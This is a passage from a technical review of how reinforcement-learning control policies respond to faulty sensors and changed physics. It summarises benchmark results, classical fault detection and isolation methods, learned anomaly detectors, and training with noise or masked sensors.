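Observation noise of 0.10 cut the return by 84 percent. Raising it to 0.15 cut only another 5 points because little return was left to lose. Command noise cut the return by 34 percent at 0.10 and by another 12 points at 0.15. Finding out how much observation noise this policy tolerates would require tests at levels well below 0.10.

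Gu and colleagues also trained policies with noisy rewards and tested them without noise. The policies scored 6,812 and 6,351, better than the baseline, which may be a benefit of the noise or variation between training runs. Either way, differences of 10 or 20 percent between separately trained policies are weak evidence of a fault's effect, though the loss from observation noise is far larger.

In the gridworld experiment of Wibowo and colleagues, which fault did more harm depended on the learning algorithm. They either shifted the agent's view by one cell or made the obstacles start moving, which is a change in the dynamics, and each agent kept learning after the change. Based on their reported averages over five runs, the shifted view lowered DQN's success rate over the next 150 episodes by about 55 percentage points compared with no change, while the moving obstacles lowered it by about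 19 points. For PPO, the moving obstacles were the most harmful of all the changes tested, and the shifted view caused only a small decline. Neither sensor faults nor faults in the physics are therefore worse in general.

In RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark, Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train policies to control a simulated robot hand from images, then changed the camera's position, angle and field of view without changing the hand's physics. The success rate of one method, PIE-G, fell from about 86 percent to 71 percent under the easier camera changes and 16 percent under the harder ones. The most resilient method, SGQN, fell from about 89 percent to 73 percent and 51 percent. The starting rates are approximate because Wibowo and colleagues estimated them from the published learning curves. A moved camera resembles a biased sensor in that most of the information is still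 there, but these policies had no way to correct for the new viewpoint.

Robustness to one visual change is also a poor predictor of robustness to another. CURL, a third method in the benchmark, kept a success rate of 61 percent when the camera moved slightly but dropped from 86 percent to below 1 percent when only colours and textures changed.

### One broken sensor among many

A single useless reading can bring down a policy that has plenty of good ones. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, compared four learning algorithms with a controller that uses no observations at all. It moves each joint of a simulated walking or swimming robot along a wave:

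target angle = a × sin(θ + φ) + b

Here a is the size of the swing, b its midpoint, and φ a shift that lets joints move out of step. The angle θ advances at one speed for half of the cycle and another for the other half. An optimiser tunes these numbers, about a dozen, using only the score of whole episodes.

With working sensors, soft actor-critic (SAC) was the best of the learning algorithms and far outscored the waves on most tasks. Its average return was 10,538 on HalfCheetah, against 2,400 for the waves, and 4,039 on the one-legged Hopper, against 1,241. The waves scored higher only on the swimming robot, with 356 against 240.

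Raffin and colleagues then corrupted the first entry of the agents' observation vector. The agents had trained on healthy sensors, in ten separate runs each. Some tests added random noise to the entry, and others fixed it at 0 or at 5. SAC's performance deteriorated rapidly with both faults. Of these agents, PPO and a simple random-search method held up best, but they also lost return. The waves were unaffected because they use no sensor readings.

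The policy barely needed the broken entry. When the researchers trained SAC with noise on that entry from the start, it learned to ignore the entry and coped with the fault. Ordinary training doesn't discourage a policy from depending on an unimportant input, because the dependence doesn't reduce its reward while the input stays in its normal range. In Hopper, for example, the first entry is the height of the torso, usually a little over a metre. A policy can come to depend on that number without needing it, and then respond wildly to a reading of 5 metres.

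The wave controller has the opposite weakness, because it cannot respond to a disturbance it does not measure. It lost performance when the researchers pushed the robots with random forces of 5 newtons about 50 times an episode. Not reacting at all is the extreme case of the trade-off between weak and strong reactions in the one-number loop.

The waves were unaffected by sensor faults partly because the joint controller, which turns their target angles into torques, always received correct measurements in the experiment. A frozen encoder feeding this controller, as in the earlier example, would disturb the waves too.

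An older test examined missing sensor readings. In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network to drive in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, and then searched for a short, readable program that imitates it. The program's acceleration rule uses two of the car's 29 sensors, engine speed and position across the track. With working sensors the network was faster, lapping the easier track in 54 seconds against the program's 62.

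The team then blocked those two sensors during the race, so their readings were sometimes correct and sometimes null. Neither controller had trained with missing readings. The table shows how many metres each drove before crashing.

| Track | Chance that a reading is blocked | Neural network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | 50% | 21 | 1,976 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 90% | 17 | 200 |
| Aalborg | 50% | 71 | 1,477 |
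| Aalborg | 90% | 20 | 287 |

Verma and colleagues chose the two sensors because their programs depend heavily on them, so the choice did not favour the program. The network had 27 other working sensors, yet it crashed within 71 metres every time. The program probably did better partly because it reacts more gently. Over a fault-free race on the easier track, its steering commands had a standard deviation of 0.13, against 0.60 for the network. The program also adds up its last five readings, which reduces the effect of a single bad one, although another part of its rule responds strongly to sudden jumps in engine speed.

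### Agents that trained with the fault

The broadest of the older tests, by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues in 2020, trained agents with stuck and dropped sensors. The researchers ran D4PG and DMPO, two strong algorithms of the time, on four simulated tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. Each run lasted 30,000 episodes, with five random seeds per setting. The chance of a failure ranged from 0 to 0.7, and outages lasted up to 50 steps. The score was the average return over the last 100 episodes of training, and the researchers did not separately test the agents on healthy or newly broken sensors.

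Stuck and dropped sensors both significantly lowered final performance in the tests. At the mildest setting, where a sensor fails with probability 0.01 for a single step, the agents still came close to their best return. These agents had thousands of episodes to adjust to the faults, so a policy first exposed to such a fault in service would probably do worse.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also tested mild faults in combination. Their combined benchmark adds slight noise, short delays, small changes in body dimensions and ten useless extra inputs to that mildest setting. Each had done little harm alone, but together they cut D4PG's return from 999 to 788 on the four-legged robot and from 934 to 103 on the humanoid. The benchmark does not isolate the sensors' share of the loss.

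Comparing the same paper's results on sensor faults and changed physics can be misleading. The agents in the sensor sweep trained with their fault. In one test of changes in body length, mass and friction, however, the researchers took a D4PG policy that had finished training without any fault and altered the robot, and in many cases the policy failed completely. Comparing these results makes the physics changes look more dangerous. When the researchers varied the physics during training as well, the main effect was slower learning. That result is the fairer comparison with the sensor sweep, although the researchers did not match the severity of the two kinds of fault.

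Agents can also learn to ignore a useless input if it is present from the start of training. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added up to 100 entries of random noise to the observation vector, and the agents still reached their best performance on three of the four tasks. SAC collapsed over one unimportant sensor because that sensor changed after training.

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest comparison of policies trained with and without the same fault. A simulated mobile robot had 50 steps to reach a goal in a 10-metre-square maze. One of its sensors failed inside a square zone that measured 3, 5 or 7 metres on each side, and the largest zone covered about half of the maze. In some tests, the 20 readings from the robot's lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances to obstacles,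 acquired random errors of up to 5 metres. In others, the camera image went black.

Before starting, the researchers had to fix the simulator's scoring. It used the lidar to detect collisions, so noise on the lidar could register crashes that never happened. They switched to detecting collisions from physical contact and removed a part of the reward that also came from the lidar.

In policies trained without it, a fault in the largest lidar zone cut the success rate of the TD3 algorithm from 87.2 to 51.4 percent and that of PPO from 83.0 to 35.2 percent. The robot still received its exact distance and angle to the goal, so it lost only its view of the obstacles.

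The outcomes of 100 PPO episodes show what training with a small noisy zone changed.

| Trained with | Tested with | Reached the goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | No fault | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| No fault | 7-metre zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| 3-metre zone | No fault | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| 3-metre zone | 7-metre zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

The policy trained without the noise often stood still inside the zone until the episode ran out. The policy trained with the noise kept driving, so it reached the goal more often but also crashed more than twice as often. The reward favors driving on. Reaching the goal scores 1 point and crashing scores −1. An episode that runs out of time also scores −1, because each of the 50 steps subtracts 0.02. With a 49 percent chance of success, driving on therefore scores about −0.02 on average before the small step penalties, compared with −1 for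 standing still. For a real robot near people the consequences would be very different, and a robot with a higher success rate under the fault could be more dangerous.

Training under the fault did not help every algorithm. TD3 trained with the 3-metre lidar zone did worse than TD3 trained without it in every test, including the tests with noise.

Wisniewski and colleagues ran a simpler test with the camera, removing all the obstacles and placing the goal at the centre of a blacked-out zone. PPO trained without blackouts fell from 100 successes in 100 episodes to 5 when the zone was present, because the robot usually stopped once it entered. After training with blackouts, it succeeded 75 times, mostly by moving in circles until it touched the goal, a strategy that would work poorly in a room with furniture.

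Recurrent PPO and DreamerV3, which learns an internal model of its surroundings, both have memory that carries information from step to step. When trained without the blackout, both consistently failed to reach the blacked-out goal. After training with a 3-metre blackout zone, DreamerV3 reached it in 87 of 100 episodes, the best of the four algorithms tested, and recurrent PPO in 66, the worst. A policy with memory can store the goal's position, but training without faults never requires it to.

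### When a stale reading does more harm than a missing one

In most of the camera experiments, a frozen picture was worse than a black one, because the policy kept correcting an error it had already fixed. Suppose the last picture before a freeze shows the gripper 5 centimetres to the left of a cup. The policy correctly moves the gripper to the right, but when the gripper arrives, the picture still shows the gap, so the policy keeps moving it to the right, past the cup or into it. A black picture shows no gap to close. For the same reason, the one-number loop ended further off when its sensor froze at the last good reading than when it froze at 0.

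A black camera image may also make the arm move less. With the scene camera black, π0.5's average movement command fell from 0.76 to 0.58 and GR00T's from 0.80 to 0.54. With that camera frozen, the averages were 0.71 and 0.67. Smaller movements do less damage to a table full of objects. But neither policy was trained on black images, so their training does not ensure this response, and another network might move the arm violently.

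In one clear exception, from the same study, blackout caused more dropped objects than freezing when the wrist camera failed after the gripper had closed. Without proprioception, π0.5 dropped the object in 28.7 percent of episodes with a black wrist camera and 6.7 percent with a frozen one. For GR00T, the gap was the 36 points mentioned earlier. With proprioception, the gap was 2 or 3 points, too small to be sure of.

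This exception fits the explanation, because a frozen reading becomes wrong only as the true value changes. Once the gripper holds a cup, the cup moves with the hand, so an old wrist-camera image of the gripper closed around the cup is still accurate enough for holding on. The black image removes that information, and the gripper commands start to flicker between open and closed.

The timing of the freeze affects success in the same way. π0.5 never succeeded with the wrist camera frozen from the start, but it succeeded in 69.3 percent of episodes when the freeze came after the gripper closed. π0.5 without proprioception was the only one of the four policies that succeeded more often with a late freeze of the wrist camera than with a late blackout, at 42.7 against 20.0 percent. Even for that policy, the freeze led to more episodes with excess joint speed.

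The TORCS result is a different kind of exception. A null is clearly a missing reading, yet the neural driver crashed almost at once, so an obvious gap in the data is no protection by itself. Verma and colleagues did not test a frozen sensor, so their results cannot be used to tell which fault is worse. Software has to convert a null to a number before a neural network can use it, and a zero would place the car exactly on the centre line, which is another default that is also a valid reading.

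The danger of a missing reading also depends on the machine. The maze robot that stopped inside the blacked-out zone failed at its task but hit nothing. A racing car at speed or a robot balanced on one leg cannot stop safely by doing less. For these machines, a missing reading can be as dangerous as a frozen one, so a test plan should include both and run long enough for the frozen reading to go out of date.

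## Detecting a fault and telling a bad sensor from changed physics

In the tests by Suh and colleagues, an arm with a frozen camera moved almost normally for about a second before it went astray. A monitor that raised an alarm within that second could prevent much of the damage. Engineers call this step detection, and the next step, finding which part has failed, isolation. Isolation is harder because some sensor faults produce exactly the same readings as some motor faults, whatever the machine does.

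### Simple checks on the readings

The simplest checks don't require a model of the machine. Suppose the shoulder joint can travel from −1.2 to 1.5 radians and moves at most 0.06 radians per step.

| Check | Alarm | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Reading below −1.2 or above 1.5 | A freeze at −1.5 | Any false reading inside the range, including 0 |
| Flat line | Eight exact repeats in a row | A freeze, or a long dropout | Bias, drift, noise, scattered dropouts |
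| Rate of change | Reading moves by more than 0.06 in one step | A jump from 0.38 to 0, or large noise | A freeze at the last good value, drift, small bias |
| Second sensor | Two sensors of the same angle differ by more than 0.03 | Any larger error in one of them | Errors that both sensors share |

The flat-line check works because noise changes the last digits of a healthy reading. Suppose the noise spreads a motionless joint's readings evenly over ten distinguishable values. Each reading then has a 1 in 10 chance of repeating the one before, and eight repeats in a row have a chance of 1 in 100 million. At the Fetch arm's 25 steps per second, that is roughly one false alarm in 46 days. Waiting for eight repeats delays detection by eight steps, during which a joint turning by 0.02 radians per step moves 0.16 radians from the frozen value. The check also distinguishes a frozen sensor from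 a jammed joint, whose readings still vary with noise. It fails when the sensor is too coarse to register the noise, because the readings then repeat whenever the joint stands still.

The rate check can usually detect a fault only at onset, so it misses any fault already present at start-up, like the miscalibrated vane on Lion Air 610.

Comparing two sensors is the only check in the table that rules out a fault in the physics. If the joint slips, both sensors measure the slip and still agree, so a disagreement means that a sensor is wrong. The monitor needs a third sensor to identify the faulty one by majority vote.

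### Residuals in the one-number loop

A model of the machine allows a stricter check on a single sensor. The model predicts each reading from the previous reading and action, and the residual is the difference between the actual reading and the prediction. In the one-number loop, x′ = 1.1x + u with u = −0.6o, the residual is

r = o′ − 1.1o − u

It is zero while everything works. If a bias b begins, the first false reading is compared with a prediction from a true one, so the residual is b. From then on both readings contain the bias:

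r = (x′ + b) − 1.1(x + b) − u = −0.1b

A bias of 0.1 therefore produces a residual of 0.1 at the first step and −0.01 at every later step. A monitor that misses the fault at the first step then has to detect a residual a tenth of the size.

A drift has no such jump. If the bias grows by k per step, the residual starts at k, shrinks to zero after ten steps, and then grows with the opposite sign.

If the sensor freezes at c, the reading, the prediction and the policy's push are all constant, and the residual is c − 1.1c + 0.6c = 0.5c. A freeze at 0.1 gives a residual of 0.05 at every step. A freeze at 0 gives a residual of 0, because the policy applies no push and the model predicts no movement. Meanwhile the true state grows by 10 percent per step, so an error of 0.001 passes 1 after 73 steps. A good policy keeps the state close to 0, so the reading is most likely to be near 0 when the sensor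 freezes.

| Fault | Residual after the first faulty step |
|---|---|
| Sensor bias b | −0.1b |
| Sensor drift, k per step | k − 0.1 × the present bias |
| Sensor frozen at c | 0.5c |
| Sensor reports half the true error | −0.5u |
| Sensor noise, standard deviation σ | Random, standard deviation 1.49σ, each value correlated with the next |
| Motor offset d | d |
| Motor at half strength | −0.5u |
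| Growth of 1.3 instead of 1.1 | 0.2x |
| Noise in the dynamics, standard deviation ω | Random, standard deviation ω, no correlation |

Noise is the only fault in the table whose source can be identified from the pattern of the residuals. With sensor noise, the residual is ε′ − 1.1ε, where ε is the error in the earlier reading and ε′ the error in the later one. Each error enters two successive residuals, first with a factor of 1 and then with a factor of −1.1, so the correlation between neighbouring residuals is −1.1/(1 + 1.1²), or about −0.50. A random push on the state enters only one residual, because the next prediction starts from a reading that already includes it, so the correlation is zero. Fifty residuals, or two seconds of data on the Fetch arm, are enough to estimate the correlation to within about 0.14 and so distinguish the two cases well. If both kinds of noise are equally strong,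 the correlation is −0.34.

### Different faults, identical readings

The table contains two pairs that the residual cannot separate. After onset, the readings of a sensor with bias b follow the rule

o′ = 1.1o + u − 0.1b

which is also the rule for a healthy sensor and a motor with an offset of −0.1b. The rule holds for every push u, so no choice of actions can tell the two apart. Both readings settle at −0.2b. The true states differ, at −1.2b for the biased sensor and −0.2b for the offset motor. With a bias of 0.1 the state is 0.12 off target in one case and 0.02 in the other, and only the first breaks the tolerance of 0.05 used earlier. The same goes for a sensor that reports half the true error and a motor at half strength.

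A log of starting images does not reveal the mirrored camera from the discussion of definitions. In that example, by Wibowo and colleagues, the robot's usual starting side switches at the same time as its image becomes mirrored, so the starting images look the same as before.

Movement reveals that something is wrong, but not which part has changed. Suppose instead that the camera is fine, the robot starts on each side as often as before, and its wheels are wired backwards. If the room is symmetrical, this robot receives the same images after the same commands as the robot with the faulty camera. No amount of data from that one camera could distinguish such a pair of faults. Wibowo and colleagues leave identifying the changed part from data to future research.

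Faults of this type rename the states without losing information, as the section on definitions described for a bias. To distinguish them from a fault in the physics, a monitor needs information beyond the renamed readings, such as the jump when the fault began, a second sensor, or a landmark. For example, if an arm pushes its shoulder gently against a mechanical stop at 1.5 radians and the sensor reads 1.55, the sensor has a bias of 0.05 radians.

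### Probing actions and what they cost

Freezes are different because a frozen reading does not respond to what the machine does. For example, a sensor frozen at 0.1 can look the same as a healthy sensor on a motor that develops an offset of 0.05 when the state is 0.1. The offset holds the state at 0.1, since 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1, so both loops show a reading of 0.1, a push of −0.06 and a residual of 0.05 at every step. An extra push distinguishes the two faults at once, because only the healthy sensor's reading changes.

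In *Sliding mode based fault diagnosis with deep reinforcement learning add-ons*, Sacchi, Incremona and Ferrara (2023) distinguish passive diagnosis, which compares the machine's response with that of a model, from active diagnosis, which injects extra signals to make faults easier to detect.

Suppose the encoder in the one-number loop has come loose from its shaft. Its reading stays near 0 but still has electronic noise of 0.01, so it passes the flat-line check. Its residuals also look much like healthy ones. Meanwhile, the true state will typically pass 1 after about 45 steps. Healthy residuals have a standard deviation of 0.015 and rarely exceed 0.045, so a deliberate push of 0.07 that produces no response stands out.

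In this loop, an action that differs from the best one by v lowers reward by 4.07v², so one probing push of 0.07 lowers it by 0.02. The sensor's ordinary noise takes about 135 steps to lose as much. Probing every 25 steps, to find the loose encoder in good time, would therefore lose more than five times as much reward as the noise does. The push also moves the state, and with a dead sensor the policy will not correct the change, so the monitor has to cancel it at the next step with a push of −0.077.

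On a real machine a probe can also be dangerous, for instance when a robot is balancing on one leg or holding a full cup. Probes are often unnecessary because ordinary work already moves the joints. An arm that reaches for a new target every two seconds moves most of its joints, so the monitor can check that each joint's reading changed when the joint was commanded to move. Probes are then needed only for joints that have not moved for a while.

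### Parity relations and banks of observers

Control engineers worked on isolation long before anyone trained a policy by reinforcement learning. One classical tool is the parity relation, an equation between readings and commands that holds as long as there is no fault. The residual above is an example. A machine with several sensors has several such equations, and each fault breaks a different set of them.

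Suppose the loop has a second sensor, B, that measures the same quantity, but the policy uses only sensor A. The monitor calculates one residual from A's readings, another from B's, and the difference between the two sensors' readings.

| Fault | Residual from A | Residual from B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor A has a bias of 0.1 | −0.01 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sensor B has a bias of 0.1 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.1 |
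| Motor has an offset of −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

The pattern of zeros identifies the fault, even for the bias and motor offset, which we could not tell apart using sensor A alone. This depends on the sensors failing independently. If the same workshop miscalibrated both sensors by 0.1, the pattern would be identical to that of the motor offset.

A single step's residual can be too small to find in the noise, so engineers also use observers. An observer is a simulated copy of the machine that runs beside it, receives the same commands, and continually corrects itself towards the readings:

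x̂′ = 1.1x̂ + u + 0.2(o − x̂)

The monitor tracks the gap o − x̂, where x̂ is the estimated state. Under a sensor bias b, this gap settles at −b, with a standard deviation of 1.1σ from the sensor noise. The one-step residual settles at −0.1b, with a standard deviation of 1.49σ. Relative to the noise, the bias is therefore about 13 times larger in the gap than in the residual, though the gap takes about 20 steps to get most of the way to −b. The observer also makes the onset easier to detect. Under a bias, the gap starts at b and keeps that sign for seven steps before it reverses, while under the matching motor offset it moves straight towards −b.

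A bank of observers runs several copies of an observer at once, each ignoring a different sensor. If one sensor fails, every copy except the one that ignores it develops a gap between predicted and measured readings. If a motor fails, all the copies develop gaps, unless the designer has made some of them insensitive to that motor. The method needs an accurate model, because model errors also produce gaps, and enough sensors for each copy to track the machine's state without the one it ignores.

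### A learned estimator beside the observers

Sacchi and colleagues combined a bank of observers with reinforcement learning on a simulated Franka Panda, an arm with seven joints. The learned policy estimates the error in each joint sensor instead of steering the arm, and it earns more reward the closer its estimates are. Its inputs are the seven joint readings and three numbers from an external camera that give the hand's true position, so the network can compare that position with the one implied by the joint readings. During training, the arm followed random paths while the researchers added random constant errors of up to 0.35 radians to the readings.

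Subtracting the estimated errors gives corrected joint angles, which go to the controller and to seven sliding mode observers, one per joint. Each observer uses a fast switching signal to force its estimate onto the corrected measurement. The signal needed to keep it there equals the joint's unexplained acceleration, which is the effect of the motor fault. Correcting the sensor readings first keeps their errors from appearing as motor faults.

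In the hardest test, joint 1 had both a sensor error of −0.3 radians and an oscillating motor fault, and joint 7 had a motor fault. The scheme's estimate of the sensor error was off by 0.013 radians (root mean square). Its estimates of the motor faults were off by 0.09 radians per second squared on joint 1, where the fault peaked at 3, and by 0.37 on joint 7, where it peaked at 5. It raised no alarm on those joints in a run without faults. The scheme was less accurate on small sensor errors. With an error of −0.031 radians on joint 2, its estimate was off by 0.021 radians on average, about two thirds of the error.

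The scheme depends on a camera that never fails and on exact knowledge of the arm's mass and friction. The camera gives only three coordinates at any instant, which cannot determine the errors of seven joints. Many combinations of errors fit the same image, and the network outputs the one that its training makes most likely. The good results may therefore not carry over to faults or movements unlike those in training. Sacchi and colleagues report estimation errors only for the joints they had broken, so it is unclear how much error the network wrongly assigned to the healthy ones.

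### Anomaly detectors for trained policies

Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly worked on detection alone. Their detectors learn from recordings of healthy runs and score each new step by how unusual it is. The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty step scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

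*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) is an early comparison of sensor faults with changed physics. In seven simulated environments, Danesh and Fern either corrupted up to a fifth of the policy's inputs (with noise, zeros, a wrong scale or a drift) or changed the physics (with wind, gravity or altered bodies). The policy acted on the corrupted inputs, as it would on a real machine. Four detectors, which predicted future observations and scored the error, averaged an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 for the sensor faults and 0.77 to 0.83 for the changed physics. Yet the changes in physics reduced the policies' return more in all seven environments. A corrupted reading is immediately inconsistent with earlier readings, while stronger gravity changes the trajectory only gradually.

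Drift was the exception among the sensor faults. The main detector was much better at finding it when predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one. A longer horizon makes drift easier to distinguish from noise. In the one-number loop, a new drift of k per step adds k to a one-step residual and 10k to a ten-step one, while the effect of sensor noise on the residual less than doubles. For a sensor that dropped to zero, the longer horizon made detection worse because it spread a sudden change over many steps.

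In *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024) call a change in the observations a sensory anomaly and a change in the transition dynamics a semantic anomaly. They also built a harder test. Earlier work had mostly added noise that was independent from step to step, but a smudge on a lens causes similar errors in every frame. In their test, the policy trains with independent noise, and at a random moment the noise becomes correlated in time but stays the same size. In one version the noise distorts only the readings, and in the other it alters the state.

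The detector PEDM uses several neural networks to predict the next state from the present state and action, and takes the smallest prediction error as its score. DEXTER, by Nasvytis and colleagues, calculates hundreds of statistics from the last ten readings of each sensor and checks how easily random splits of the data isolate them from the statistics of healthy readings. A year later, *DEEDEE*, by Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), cut the statistics to two, the average of the window and the similarity of the latest reading to the others. The table averages the published AUROCs over the twelve CartPole and Reacher settings that the two versions share.

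| Detector | Correlated noise in the readings | Correlated noise in the state |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| DEXTER | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| DEEDEE | 0.86 | 0.79 |

All three detected the sensor version more easily. PEDM did little better than guessing, and the residual calculation suggests why. If each error is correlated with the one two steps earlier but not with the one just before it, one-step residuals are exactly as large as before, so a detector that uses only their size can't detect the change. On Reacher, PEDM scored 0.50 or 0.51 in all three such tests with noisy readings. If each error has a correlation of 0.95 with the one before it, the residuals in the one-number loop shrink from 1.49σ to 0.35σ, so faulty steps look more normal than healthy ones. The loop doesn't fully explain PEDM's results, since PEDM scored 0.81 to 0.87 on Reacher with noise of that kind.

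PEDM was much better than DEXTER at detecting severe changes in the physics. For strong disturbances to the actions, body mass or forces on CartPole, PEDM scored between 0.90 and 1.00, while DEXTER scored between 0.55 and 0.71. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two. None of these detectors indicates which kind of fault it has found, and Aljaafari and colleagues leave open whether theirs could distinguish between patterns of noise.

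### What the newest benchmarks measure

In July 2026, *OOD-RL-Bench* compared eight detectors on nine faults in LunarLander, a simulated landing task. The best detector for each fault reached these AUROCs:

| Fault | Where it acts | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Readings | 0.999 |
| Entries dropping to zero | Readings | 0.998 |
| Readings up to ten steps old | Readings | 0.697 |
| Stuck actuator | Dynamics | 0.919 |
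| All movements scaled up | Dynamics | 0.927 |
| Movements scaled up after one action only | Dynamics | 0.636 |

Stale readings are the closest of these to a frozen sensor and among the hardest to detect. Each old reading was correct when the sensor took it, so a detector that looks for impossible values won't flag it. None of the benchmarks in this section freezes a sensor at its last good value, although that fault did the most damage in the camera tests.

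The benchmark also corrects a flaw in earlier scoring. Many detectors' scores rise towards the end of every episode, with or without a fault, so a test that compares steps before and after the fault begins counts this rise as detection. One detector, which measures how fast nearby paths diverge, had an AUROC of 0.90 by that method but 0.54 when the benchmark compared each faulty step with the same step of a healthy run.

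*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, November 2026) extended the comparison to fifteen detectors and six environments, with ten separately trained policies in each. Its own detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM and 0.905 for DEXTER. ACTI's lead was larger on the mildest faults, where it scored 0.923, PEDM 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780.

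ACTI uses one network to predict each change of state and a second to predict it in reverse. The second added nothing, and the researchers recommend leaving it out. Without it, ACTI is the residual check from the one-number loop with a learned model. Simple details helped most. Averaging the score over the last 20 steps raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 on faults of medium severity, but delayed the alarm by four steps. Including the action in the prediction added 0.010 to the AUROC. The averaged detector scores a step in about 2 microseconds. DEXTER typically takes 18 milliseconds. On the largest input it takes up to 117 milliseconds, which is longer than the Fetch arm's control step.

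These averages are weak evidence of how well the detectors handle changed physics, because three of the four faults behind them are sensor faults. The sensor faults are also somewhat unrealistic, because both benchmarks record a healthy run and corrupt the readings afterwards. The policy never reacts to the false readings, so each one is logged next to an action the policy chose from the true reading. A detector that uses actions could notice this mismatch, which would not exist on a real machine. But a real fault soon drives the machine into unusual states, which would make detection easier. It is unknown which effect is larger.

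Alarm thresholds are another obstacle to using these detectors. Mittag and colleagues set theirs so that about 5 percent of healthy steps trigger an alarm, and the detectors of Danesh and Fern gave false alarms on roughly 10 percent. At 25 steps per second, even 5 percent means more than one false alarm per second, which makes a detector useless if each alarm stops the robot. One remedy is to add up the scores over time and raise the alarm only when the sum passes a limit. Nasvytis and colleagues did this with DEXTER, aiming for a false alarm in 1 percent of healthy episodes, and on CartPole it detected correlated noise in the readings after 13 to 23 steps. In the November comparison the same method took 132 steps on average, against 11 for ACTI with its looser threshold. A walking robot can fall in fewer than 132 steps, so the acceptable delay has to be set for the particular machine, as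 the maximum freeze duration was in the one-number loop.

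## Training a policy that tolerates faulty sensors

A robot that detects a sensor fault while standing on one leg still has to choose its next action. Designers can prepare for this by simulating sensor faults during training, so that the policy learns to act despite them. The policy's tolerance depends heavily on the kind of fault it trained with. A policy that copes well with missing readings may still fail when a reading is wrong.

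### Noise during training

The simplest method adds random noise to the readings at every training step and changes nothing else, so the reward is still calculated from the true state. When Raffin and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to one entry of the observation, SAC learned to ignore that entry. A policy that ignores an entry is unaffected by any fault in it, including a reading stuck at a constant value, but this works only for entries that the task doesn't need.

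If the policy needs the reading, training with noise should make it react more weakly. The one-number loop, x′ = 1.1x + u with u = −ko, shows by how much. With gain k and sensor noise of standard deviation σ, the variance of the state and the average loss of reward per step are:

- v = k²σ² / (1 − (1.1 − k)²)
- loss = v + 1.85k²(v + σ²)

If sensor noise is the only disturbance, the best gain is about 0.16, which loses only 0.28σ² per step, compared with 1.47σ² for the original gain of 0.6. But the lower gain shrinks errors by 6 percent per step instead of halving them, and under a constant bias b the state settles at −2.7b instead of −1.2b. Real training includes other disturbances, which keep the gain above 0.16.

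In maze robot tests by Wisniewski and colleagues, training a PPO policy with noise also made it reach the goal less often when the sensors worked.

### Masking whole sensors

Random masking switches off whole sensors during training. Liu, Siravuru and colleagues (2017), in *Learning End-to-end Multimodal Sensor Policies for Autonomous Navigation*, introduced an early form called Sensor Dropout. They also added a penalty that reduces the jerk when a sensor suddenly cuts out. Peri, Pandit and colleagues (2024), in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust to Sensor Failure*, extended the idea to more sensors and combined it with a network built for missing inputs. Their procedure has five steps:

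1. Divide the observation into M sensors, such as a joint encoder or a camera.
2. For each training batch, draw a random number from 1 to M − 1, pick that many sensors at random, and drop each of them with a set probability. At least one sensor always remains.
3. For a dropped joint sensor, put in zeros and set a flag to 0. The flag is 1 while the sensor works. One small network processes all the joint readings and flags together.
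4. For a dropped camera, leave the image out altogether. A transformer, a type of network that accepts any number of inputs, combines whatever remains.
5. Train the policy as usual. Peri and colleagues used PPO for Cassie, a two-legged robot, and TD-MPC2, which learns a model of the task, for the others.

On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot with seven sensors, a policy earned a return of 900 to 950 when all the sensors worked. Without masked training, replacing a failed sensor's readings with zeros did little harm if the policy hardly used that sensor, but the worst single failure left a return 5 to 20 times lower than the mildest one. Replacing the readings with a prediction from the last ten states narrowed this difference. The policy trained with masking did better than both of these methods.

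Peri and colleagues then broke the joint sensors of a real Cassie. The ordinary policy fell whenever a shin sensor failed, while the masked policy kept walking with all four tested sensors dead. It covered 2.43 metres in 7.7 seconds, compared with 9.7 seconds at the commanded speed, and turned a full circle in 25.4 seconds, compared with a target of 24. With every sensor working, the masked policy took 10.1 seconds to cover the same distance and the ordinary policy took 8.0, so the masked policy was closer to the commanded speed. Each figure averages only two trials, but there is no sign that the masked policy performs much worse on the healthy robot.

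Masking also helped simulated robots that pick up objects or open doors. When only the joint readings and one camera or depth image were left, these policies kept roughly 70 to 80 percent of their fault-free performance. The same network trained without masking did poorly on the pick-and-place tasks, so masking matters more than the network's design. Training took 72 percent longer on average for the TD-MPC2 policies, or 27 percent longer if Walker is excluded.

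These results assume that the robot already knows which sensor has failed, since something has to set the flag. The researchers also never dropped a sensor that the joint controllers needed, so the tests don't cover faults that also change the dynamics, such as a fault in an encoder that its joint's controller uses.

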